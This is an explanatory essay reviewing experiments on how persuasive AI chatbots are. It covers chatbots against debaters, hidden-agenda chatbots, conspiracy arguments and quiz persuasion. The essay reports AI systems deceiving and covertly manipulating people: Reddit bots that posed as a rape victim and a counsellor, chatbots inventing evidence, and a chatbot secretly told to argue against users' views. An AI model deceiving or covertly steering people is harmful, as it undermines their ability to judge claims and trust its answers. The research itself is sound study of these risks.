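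Chatbots have particular trouble reaching people, because a conversation needs a willing partner. According to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI. If the landlords' association got the same response rate from 100,000 residents, about 900 would talk to its chatbot. If the chatbot moved each of them by 8 points and a leaflet moved the average recipient by only 0.2, the chatbot would be 40 times as persuasive per person. But its conversations would add up to 7,200 points, while 100,000 leaflets would add up to 20,000. The association would need 2,500 residents to talk to the chatbot to match the leaflets, and even doubling the chatbot's effect on each of the 900 would not be enough.

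Cost estimates point to a similar limit. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Yet the same researchers, as Simon and Altay quote them, consider traditional methods much easier to scale. Both can be true, because a campaign might win its first few hundred converts cheaply among people who like talking to chatbots and then run out of such people.

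### More arguments for the same attention

Limited attention also weakens McKenna's worry about the volume of AI arguments. Arguments that nobody reads have no effect, and voters in an election already receive more than they can take in. Simon and Altay add that bad information was never scarce. Making it easier to produce matters only if some demand for it is unmet, and someone who wants a story against vaccines can already find one or make one by putting a false caption on a photograph.

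Higher-quality AI content may not be much more persuasive, because people judge a message partly by who sent it. A poor-quality phone video from the BBC will have more impact than a crisp one from an unknown account. Most people rely on a few news sources, and a source that used AI to mislead its audience would risk losing them if a competitor exposed it.

This is a good answer for someone choosing what to read on her phone, but a weaker one for the councillor who has received thousands of AI-written submissions. Simon and Altay accept that flooding is a concern when people are very unsure whom to trust and lack control over what they see. The councillor is in that position because she has a duty to consider what residents send her and doesn't know who most of the senders are. Simon and Altay also accept that AI content could have more effect where little other information circulates. Their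 paper is about national elections, and its reassurance may well not apply to local disputes like the one over rent caps.

### Choosing whether to listen

Stafford stresses that people can withhold attention on purpose, arguing in a post quoted by Techdirt that they have the "agency to open themselves, or not" to persuasion. Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues talked for about 14 minutes on average, which Stafford suspects is far more sincere engagement than most people give to opposing views in daily life. He doesn't think people would inevitably let persuasive text sway them in every direction, even if it filled every screen.

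Stafford also expects other influences to counteract what a chatbot says. Whatever led a resident to her opinion, such as her rent or her friends' politics, is still there after the conversation ends, and in a campaign the other side will be talking to her too. He compares chatbots to books, which people have been able to fill with lies for thousands of years without gaining the power to convince anyone of anything. But he mentions the religious wars of the seventeenth century as a reason not to dismiss new forms of persuasion lightly.

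But refusing to listen is one of the two bad options Deller describes, because it shuts out good arguments along with bad ones. Stafford's point is a reason to think propaganda is less likely to sway the public, but it doesn't show that the public would still settle questions by argument.

### Trust in institutions

Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, argues that careless use of AI by governments, politicians, platforms and news media could do more harm than systems built to sway elections. In many countries people already dislike these uses and expect AI to make the institutions worse. They could stop believing that elections are fair because they think politicians are using AI to meddle in them, even if hardly any are. In the rent dispute, if the council used AI to summarise the submissions, the losing side might be convinced that a machine had decided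 the matter, even if the summary was fair.

Simon presents this as a reason to worry less about persuasion, but it is also a problem for the case for resistance. Mercier's vigilant listener relies on sources that have earned her trust, and Simon and Altay's answer to flooding relies on a few trusted news outlets. If AI weakened that trust, more people would be unsure whom to believe, which is one of the conditions that Simon and Altay say would make flooding a concern. But people who trusted nobody might not believe chatbots either.

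### Whether vigilance works on machines

People developed vigilance by dealing with other people, and the cues they learned to check may mean little when they come from a machine. Someone who can talk fluently about housing finance for ten minutes has usually thought about it, but a language model is just as fluent when it is wrong. Patience and warmth take effort for a person but not for a chatbot. Customers are on guard with a salesman because he earns a commission, but a chatbot has no visible stake in the answer, even if the company behind it has one. Maynard calls such qualities "honest non-signals", because the chatbot really has them but they don't indicate what they would in a human. Since being vigilant means looking for reasons to doubt, people may accept by default a source that gives them none.

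Some experimental evidence supports this. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a human, but a language model wrote every reply and argued against the participant's initial view. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, and their opinions moved more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade, and many explained that it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed. They saw little point in arguing with it, so they skipped one of the ordinary ways of testing a claim.

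Exercise times are a mild subject, and people may defend their views on rent caps more vigorously. Some of the people who talked to DebunkBot argued back. Maynard, too, offers more of a hypothesis than a finding, and accepts that people learn much of their vigilance. People learned to discount advertising over the twentieth century and could learn to discount chatbots as well. Maynard also expects vigilance to hold up better when people know a system may be trying to mislead them, face a serious decision, understand the subject or compare several sources.

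These exceptions matter for the rent dispute. Residents will probably be about as wary of a chatbot that introduces itself as the landlords' representative as they would be of a canvasser, because it has disclosed its motive. An assistant that a resident already uses for other things gives her no such warning. Vigilance also wouldn't stop the honest dealmaking Binder describes, since a listener who checks whether an offer is good for her will find that it is.

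### Small effects in close contests

A small average effect can still change the result of a close vote. Suppose the rent cap goes to a referendum with 100,000 voters and is ahead by 50,500 to 49,500. If 501 people switch sides, it loses. That is a shift of about 0.5 per cent of voters, which few experiments could detect. At Chen and colleagues' cost per persuaded voter, the landlords' association could win those votes with a chatbot for roughly $24,000 to $38,000.

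They would cost about $50,000 by traditional methods, so the association could probably have afforded them anyway. The union could also try to win them back. In a contest this close, rain on polling day might matter as much. The sceptics can fairly say that AI usually matters less than other influences on a vote, but that doesn't make small effects harmless. AI would make the biggest difference where one side used it much more than the other and the campaigners knew in advance that the result would be close.

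### When people invite the persuader in

The attention bottleneck applies to persuaders who have to look for an audience, but an AI assistant's users come to it. Someone who already asks a chatbot about tax forms and rashes may also ask it what to think of a rent cap. Simon and Altay reported that only 7% of people used generative AI for news and information about politics and 27% trusted it for that purpose, but they expected trust to grow as people used it more and it became more accurate.

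*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will have good reason to trust what their AI tells them, so the usual picture of a salesman is wrong and the difficulty will be noticing when something is off. The problem could be commercial influence, which Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) blames on the priorities of the companies that own AI platforms, comparing them to those of search engines and social media. Outsiders may also find it hard to catch, because, as *Believe Me* points out, an AI can give each reader a different version of a story, whereas everyone can see how a newspaper has covered it.

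The time people spend with an AI may matter more than its persuasive skill. *Risks from AI persuasion* agrees with the sceptics that short conversations with untrusted strangers rarely change what people do. But it suggests that friends and partners influence people much more than campaigns do, and that the supply of personal interaction currently limits persuasion. An AI only as persuasive as an ordinary person could therefore have a very large effect if people spent enough time with it.

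The sceptics' case would be much weaker if people regularly chose to have long conversations with a persuader. Attention would no longer be the main limit, and conversations as long as Stafford's 14 minutes would no longer be unusual. The people involved would already have opened themselves to persuasion, so the failures of campaign adverts, which were brief and mostly unwanted, would be weak evidence. Sceptics could still argue that settled opinions are hard to shift and that people abandon sources that mislead them, though people can do so only if they discover they were misled. A vigilant resident could reasonably come to trust a source after a year of sound advice about tax forms and rashes, and then accept its slanted answer about rent caps.

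## How persuasive AI is in experiments and in everyday use

Studies of how much a conversation with a chatbot changes people's views are much more common than studies of how many people would ever have such a conversation, because researchers can pay participants to discuss the topic of an experiment. Simon warned that success in such experiments might not lead to influence outside them, and the results of the first large field experiment mostly support his warning.

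### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

Besides the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments on political attitudes. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals, exchanged typed messages with a partner who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. As in the donation experiment, the researchers assigned partners at random, gave a control group a non-political chat, and didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. A typical conversation had six exchanges.

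The least experienced persuaders were 132 random laypeople from Prolific, an online pool of paid survey participants. Another 87 Prolific members, the "selected laypeople", had done well in a three-week tournament that 1,154 people entered. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals to argue, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Everyone except the random laypeople competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters and selected laypeople also earned a bonus for each conversation, which was larger the more persuasive they were relative to the AI.

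| Human persuaders | Their effect against control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) | 95% confidence interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |

The AI therefore moved people by about 13 points, roughly 50% more than the debaters did. Skill clearly helped the humans, since the tournament winners did much better than random laypeople. But even with years of competitive debating, the winners beat the laypeople by less than four points.

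Averages could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Their method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, which makes exceptional persuaders harder to detect. Without that adjustment, three people appeared more persuasive than the AI by the usual statistical test, but chance alone would have produced about 16 such results.

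Of the participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, their partner's values or open questions were no more persuasive than those who said they had relied on facts.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI with campaign adverts instead of people. In two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, seven leading models outperformed standard adverts, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. Tadepalli and Linch both cite an analysis that pooled seven earlier studies and found AI and humans about equally persuasive. Most of the variation between those studies came from the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote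 a single message. The newer experiments used better models in live conversation, so the earlier findings are only weak evidence against their results.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI from both sides. They first brought back 43 of the debaters for two four-hour coaching sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with about 50% more checkable claims, but they were only one point more persuasive than before, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

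The researchers then tested a version of the AI that wrote messages of about the debaters' length and waited about a minute and a half before sending each one. In the first experiment, debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. The constrained AI lost its lead over the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval -1.7 to 1.6).

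The constraint also cut the number of fact-checkable claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims explains most of the AI's advantage. Slowing the AI down lowered participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of how enjoyable the chat was and how well the partner understood them fell by only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

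This is good evidence that speed and length matter, but weaker evidence that the number of claims is the reason. Only the handicap was a true experiment, and it changed the length, delay and number of claims at once. The other findings are correlations.

Tomaino offers a different explanation. His participants argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI, and he suggests that arguing strengthens people's views because they have to think up reasons for them. When he and his co-author told participants that the AI could change its mind, or asked them to try to persuade it, the participants argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The AI also lost its advantage when it sent a message that nobody could answer.

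Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants when they were talking to an AI, but a partner who types 300 words in under a second is easy to recognize as one. Participants rated the slowed-down AI as 7.5 points more human, so the handicap might have worked partly by making people more willing to argue. This can't be the whole explanation, because the number of claims predicted persuasiveness just as well among the human persuaders alone. An experiment that changed the number of claims while holding speed and length fixed would help to separate the effect of the claims from the effect of seeming human.

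Even if claims are what persuades people, Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one fact that matters to a particular listener, or people might take the list's length as a sign that the case is strong. The difference matters for epistemic autonomy. A resident who changes her mind because one of 37 claims answers her worry about rent caps is responding to a reason, but if she changes it because there were 37 claims, she is using a shortcut that anyone who can produce many claims quickly could exploit.

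### What is left after ten months

In September 2026, the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among these people the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

After ten months, about a seventh of the AI's original effect remained, at least as large a share as for the humans. This is a little surprising if the AI won by giving people no time to think, since opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster. It also makes it unlikely that participants had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear, because few people would keep that up for so long. But most of the effect did fade, so a landlords' association that wanted to win a vote on rent caps would do best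 to hold its conversations in the last few days before the vote, or to repeat them. Nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

### A chatbot with a hidden opinion

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked it about baseball or sinus treatments. Many people noticed, but a company that wanted to steer its users could be much subtler, and would have weeks or years to do it rather than 14 minutes.

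Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this by building a chatbot service of their own. (Joshua Kalla also co-wrote the analysis of 40 campaign experiments that the sceptics rely on.) They invited nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email, and 4,423 signed up. For the first four weeks participants simply used the service, planning trips and looking things up, so that they would come to know and trust it. The researchers then divided the 3,160 who were still active into three groups at random:

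- For 1,422 people, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue against their own view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone with no conditions attached.
- Another 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- The remaining 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, but after eight weeks they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly challenged their view.

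The hidden instruction limited the chatbot to adding a sentence or two about basic income, at most once in a conversation, and only when the conversation had already turned to something like jobs or taxes. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions on it and it fits naturally into talk about work and money. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

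| Outcome | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in an imagined ballot on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for the ballot | -1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, so a shift of 0.034 standard deviations is tiny. The open conversation shifted answers about ten times as much as eight weeks of hints did.

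The result from the open conversation also supports the British findings. On a scale from 1 to 5, a shift of 0.49 is about 12% of the range, almost the same as the 13 points out of 100 that Hackenburg and colleagues found with different people, topics and models. The effect of the hidden persuasion was about 1% of the range.

### Why the hints did so little

The chatbot mostly had no opportunity to persuade people. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to hear about basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on the home page, but 40% of the group still never came across the subject. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, or roughly two per person in eight weeks. The passages that named it had a median length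 of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Some contained hardly any argument, and the chatbots that were supposed to oppose basic income often began by listing its benefits.

Lack of exposure doesn't fully explain why the hidden instruction persuaded people less than the open conversation did. The instruction raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations came entirely from those people, they moved by an average of 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which is still a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

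Forgetting probably accounts for some of the rest. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for basic income within a day of the final survey, the same calculation gives 0.14. That comparison is only suggestive, because people ended up in this group through their own choice of topics. Participants whose earlier chats suggested they would give the chatbot the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those expected to give the fewest, but their views shifted no further.

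In a smaller test beforehand, in July 2026, the team secretly told the chatbot to argue to about half of the participants that social media is good for mental health, and to give the others a balanced account. This time they paid participants to discuss social media. The one-sided chatbot moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as the hints about basic income and about half as much as the open conversation. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03, which was no longer detectable, after nine.

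So people can be quite persuadable when they don't know a chatbot has taken a side. Users of the social-media chatbot were already discussing the subject, while users of the basic-income one usually weren't. The two topics differ in other ways, and the team didn't plan the pilot's analysis in advance, but the contrast in results is large.

So in the rent dispute, an assistant with a hidden bias against rent caps could affect residents who ask it about them, but would barely affect those who use it for recipes and tax forms. Few people seem to ask about politics. In one week of September 2026, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for advice on how to vote. On the researchers' own service, 0.3% of conversations were about immigration and 0.04% were about abortion. People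 who do raise politics are probably the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

### What the field experiment leaves open

The study rules out large effects from occasional hints, but its results are less certain than the headline figure suggests. The confidence interval for the imagined ballot reaches 3.7 percentage points, and a shift of that size across a whole electorate would decide many referendums.

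A company could try harder to influence users by telling its chatbot to raise politics more often, training it specifically to persuade, or feeding it slanted sources. Velez and colleagues think that users would notice, and they have some evidence. Even with the gentle hints in their study, people in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased and was trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. But the differences were small, about 0.13 points on five-point scales, and these users sent about as many messages as everyone else, which suggests that the company would lose little business.

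Other features of the experiment could have raised or lowered the result. Paying participants for ten conversations a week probably created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would. But participants had agreed to a study that might show them persuasive material, which may have made them wary. They had also used the chatbot for only a month when the hints began. Participants who already trusted it shifted by 0.060 standard deviations and those who didn't by 0.021, though the difference could be due to chance. The most worrying case from the sceptics' debate, an assistant that someone has come to trust over years, therefore remains largely untested.

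Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk that AI poses to democracies. This seems right for a general-purpose assistant with a hidden agenda, but less clearly so for a chatbot that people consult for help deciding how to vote. Those users bring the topic and their attention to the conversation, as in the survey experiments. NPR and others reported during the 2026 midterm campaign that some Americans were using chatbots this way.

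### Looking for effects in the world

In November 2026, Tadepalli looked for real-world effects of persuasive AI and found almost none. One might expect such effects if AI can out-argue champion debaters and every campaign and intelligence agency can rent it.

The midterm elections offer some evidence of how persuasive AI is in everyday use. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. If the adverts had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead they lost badly, and polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. A few campaigns used chatbots to text voters, but one reported that only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied, and only 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

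Foreign propaganda made with AI also seems to have had little effect. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used ChatGPT described five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many of the operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that posted in favour of letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China, and doubts they changed anybody's mind.

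These cases don't all fail for the same reason. AI-made adverts probably have only a weak effect, because adverts rarely move voters much, whoever makes them. The polling comparison adds little, since polls miss for many reasons and an unpopular party can run good adverts and still lose.

The problem with the texting chatbots is that few people reply to them. Suppose a campaign in a state with four million voters texts a million of them and gets the same 1.7% response. If all 17,000 people who replied moved as far as participants did in Velez and colleagues' open conversation, about 3,600 would change sides. That is less than 0.1% of the state's voters, too few for any poll to detect. Chatbots could therefore be as persuasive as the experiments suggest without visibly affecting election results. We can learn a good deal from the midterms about how few people chatbots reached, but almost nothing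 about how persuasive they were.

The main difficulty with covert accounts is measuring their influence. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and clumsy ones are presumably easier to catch. Its first report also dates from 2024, before models clearly outperformed people in the persuasion experiments.

Linch recounts how researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to run accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users in how often they changed minds. They also lied, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In an earlier test by OpenAI, contractors had rated GPT-4o's written arguments at only about the 78th percentile of human ones from the same kind of discussion. Linch infers that laboratory studies, which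 have to follow ethical rules, may understate how persuasive the same model can be when the people using it ignore those rules.

The two percentiles come from different measures, contractors' ratings in one case and users' responses in the other, so the lies may not explain the gap. On r/ChangeMyView, AI persuaded people in ordinary conversations that nobody had been paid to have, so the case is a real exception to Tadepalli's conclusion. It still fits the other evidence here fairly well, because this was the one setting where people had come for an argument.

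Linch ranks current AI below the median professional at persuasion. That is defensible if persuasion includes getting an audience in the first place, but it seems too low as a judgement of how well AI argues once somebody is listening. When persuasive effects don't appear in everyday use, the main reason is that the conversations that could produce them aren't happening.

### How far this is from super-persuasion

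None of the results comes close to showing that AI could convince anyone of anything. More than half of the people who initially opposed a proposal still didn't support it after talking to the AI. The AI beat the best humans tested by four or five points on a 100-point scale, and that lead disappeared when it had to write at their speed. These humans were also typing to people they didn't know. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test experienced politicians or negotiators, people the listener already knew, or anyone speaking face to face. Those groups include most of the people one would name as the best persuaders alive.

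Producing claims faster won't close the gap either. In the second experiment, going from 12 claims to 37 was associated with 4.2 extra points. Hackenburg and colleagues plot claims on a logarithmic scale, which treats every doubling as equal, and here each doubling corresponded to about 2.6 points. At that rate, an AI would need some 2,800 claims to move people by 30 points. It made roughly one claim for every 50 words, so the conversation would run to about 140,000 words, longer than most novels. This extrapolates well beyond the data, but it suggests that a much more persuasive AI would need something other than volume, such as a better sense of which claim will matter to whom, or a long relationship with the listener. Models released since the experiments ended in May 2026 may already be better at choosing claims to suit the listener.

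The shortfall seems to matter little for Deller's argument. If the AI in the earlier mixed case convinced people 48% of the time, the share of opponents it won over here, instead of 95%, the probability that a convincing claim is true would be 61% instead of 57%. The comparison is imperfect because supporting a policy isn't the same as accepting a factual claim. Still, it suggests that an AI doesn't need to be super-persuasive to cause most of the damage, provided it is indifferent to truth and supplies half of the arguments people hear. Going by the field evidence, AI now supplies far less than half of political arguments.

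## Whether true claims persuade better than false ones

Deller's argument requires AI to be roughly as persuasive with false claims as with true ones. In the earlier mixed case, a convincing claim was only 57% likely to be true. If the AI succeeded half as often with false claims as with true ones, that likelihood would rise to 70%, close to the 75% for human persuaders alone. Most of the damage would be prevented if AI were moderately more persuasive with true claims.

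The experiments so far suggest that true claims persuade little or no better than false ones in a single conversation with someone who is unsure. True claims do better when listeners already know something about the subject, when they hear a correction, or when the AI won't argue for false claims.

### More persuasion, less accuracy

Before their contests with debaters and canvassers, some of the same researchers ran a much larger study of what makes a chatbot persuasive. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue for 707 political positions in conversations with 76,977 British adults. They varied the models' size, training and instructions. They had an AI model with web access rate 466,769 of the chatbots' factual claims from 0, completely inaccurate, to 100, completely accurate. On a sample of messages,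 its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers. 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

Post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence. With it, the model moved people by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible.

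The most effective training method used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. The procedure did not reward accuracy, and accuracy fell. The table compares this method with two other changes to the models.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
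|---|---|---|
| Sending the reply with the highest predicted effect (open models) | +2.3 points | -2.2 points |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 points | -12.5 points |
| Training open models to imitate successful conversations | +0.3 points (could be chance) | +4.9 points |

Telling a model to rely on facts could make its claims less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o had this instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and may have run out of accurate ones.

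Chatbots can make inaccurate claims even when they are instructed to be truthful. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, assigned voters in the United States, Canada and Poland to chatbots that argued for one of two leading candidates. In the American experiment, with 2,306 participants, the conversations moved candidate preference by about three points out of 100, and around a third of that remained after 41 days. The chatbots for Donald Trump made more inaccurate claims than those for Kamala Harris, although both had instructions to be truthful. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know". A campaign could therefore mislead voters more than its rival does, even if nobody told its chatbot to lie.

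### Whether the false claims do the persuading

The chatbots that made more false claims usually made more claims of every kind, so the false claims may not be what made them more persuasive. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions that Hackenburg and colleagues identified had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. These chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average was 5.6 claims with 16% inaccurate. They therefore made roughly 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, compared with about 5 and 1 for the average chatbot. Either increase could explain the extra persuasion.

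Other results from the 2025 experiments suggest that the inaccuracy was a by-product. After controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that making more inaccurate claims made a chatbot more persuasive. Training models to imitate successful conversations improved their accuracy without detectably reducing their persuasiveness. Telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

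Lin and colleagues found no link between accuracy and persuasive success either. A reviewer of the paper suggested deliberately adding or removing misinformation, since a correlation can't show how false claims affect an audience.

These findings make it unlikely that false claims are inherently more persuasive than true ones, but they don't seem to make a chatbot less persuasive either. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with changes of opinion and with participants' sense of having learned a lot. The total number of claims also predicted a persuader's effect better than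 the number of accurate claims did.

So it matters whether a chatbot persuades with facts or with claims that look like facts. Suppose the landlords' chatbot tells a resident that construction fell by 30% in the year after a neighbouring city capped its rents. She gets a number, a place and a date even if the chatbot made the number up. Unless she already knows the figure or looks it up, she can't respond differently to a true figure than to a false one.

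Lin and colleagues' chatbots were more persuasive when they used fact-based arguments than when they talked about the candidates' personalities, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, and became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. This is good evidence that factual content persuades people. But it doesn't show that the accurate claims were responsible, because the ban on facts removed accurate and inaccurate claims together.

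### The same chatbot on both sides

A better test is to have the same chatbot argue for the truth with some people and against it with others. Costello and colleagues did this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The chatbot was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. A fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true, so arguing against a theory almost always meant arguing for the truth.

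The researchers chose unsure participants because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways, which would have made the two directions hard to compare. They allowed the chatbots to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. Afterwards, they told the deceived participants about the deception and corrected the false claims in a second conversation.

In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a conspiracy theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against one. The difference could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, the ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and about as effectively.

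| Chatbot | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | Fall ÷ rise | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 0.9 | 27% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 1.1 | 23% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 0.7 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 1.6 | 89% |
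| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 0.9 | 82% |

The fourth column is a rough version of the truth-sensitivity ratio, calculated from points of belief instead of success rates. For the five chatbots that were free to invent evidence, it ranges from 0.7 to 1.6 and averages about 1, the value at which truth makes no difference. The last column provides no evidence that lying makes chatbots more persuasive. Of the three newer models in the table, Claude made the fewest false claims in support of the theories and raised belief in them the most, though the models differ in many other ways.

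Participants also seemed to prefer being misled. In the first two experiments, they rated arguments for a theory as stronger than arguments against one, and reported learning more new information from them. In the first experiment, their trust in AI also rose more after arguments for a theory. Costello and colleagues suggest this may be because participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so a chatbot that argued against the theory was challenging their judgement. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that competition will favour honest AI because users prefer it, but these participants would have had trouble acting on such a preference because nothing in the conversation indicated which chatbot was honest.

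People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, both to believe a theory and to doubt it, so trust did not make them more sensitive to truth. People who used AI often were harder to persuade.

### What listeners already know

The researchers in the conspiracy experiments asked participants for theories they were unsure about, so participants had little knowledge to draw on. On many other questions, people know at least part of the answer. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion with a ten-question quiz in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. They recruited 1,242 Americans, some to take the quiz and others to act as persuaders. Quiz takers worked alone, with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and could earn a bonus for correct answers. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to steer the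 quiz taker towards the right answer or the wrong one.

Some questions were ordinary trivia, some asked about events two weeks ahead, and others included a made-up wrong answer. One of these asked whether the Incan or the nonexistent "Shiamesh" civilisation lacked a written language. The researchers warned quiz takers that their partner's input might not be helpful.

| Quiz takers | Correct when the persuader steered them right | Correct when the persuader steered them wrong |
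|---|---|---|
| With a human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| With the AI | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Compared with them, people were 12.2 percentage points more accurate when the AI argued for right answers and 15.1 points less accurate when it argued for wrong ones. The difference in size between these effects was too small to detect reliably in this experiment, so these results alone don't show that truth had an advantage here either.

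People who already get 70% right have only 30 points to gain and 70 to lose. The AI achieved about 41% of the possible improvement and about 22% of the possible damage. When the researchers excluded 12 questions that more than 90% of people had answered correctly on their own, the AI raised accuracy by 15.3 points and lowered it by 10.9. True claims look more persuasive on these measures, but this doesn't mean that quiz takers could spot a lie, since many may just have known the answer.

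The AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders but less truth-sensitive. When it argued for the right answer, quiz takers chose that answer 88.6% of the time. When it argued for a wrong answer, they chose that answer 45.7% of the time, giving a ratio of 1.9. For human persuaders the ratio was 2.4. Both ratios overstate how truth-sensitive the persuaders were, because many people would have chosen the right answer anyway.

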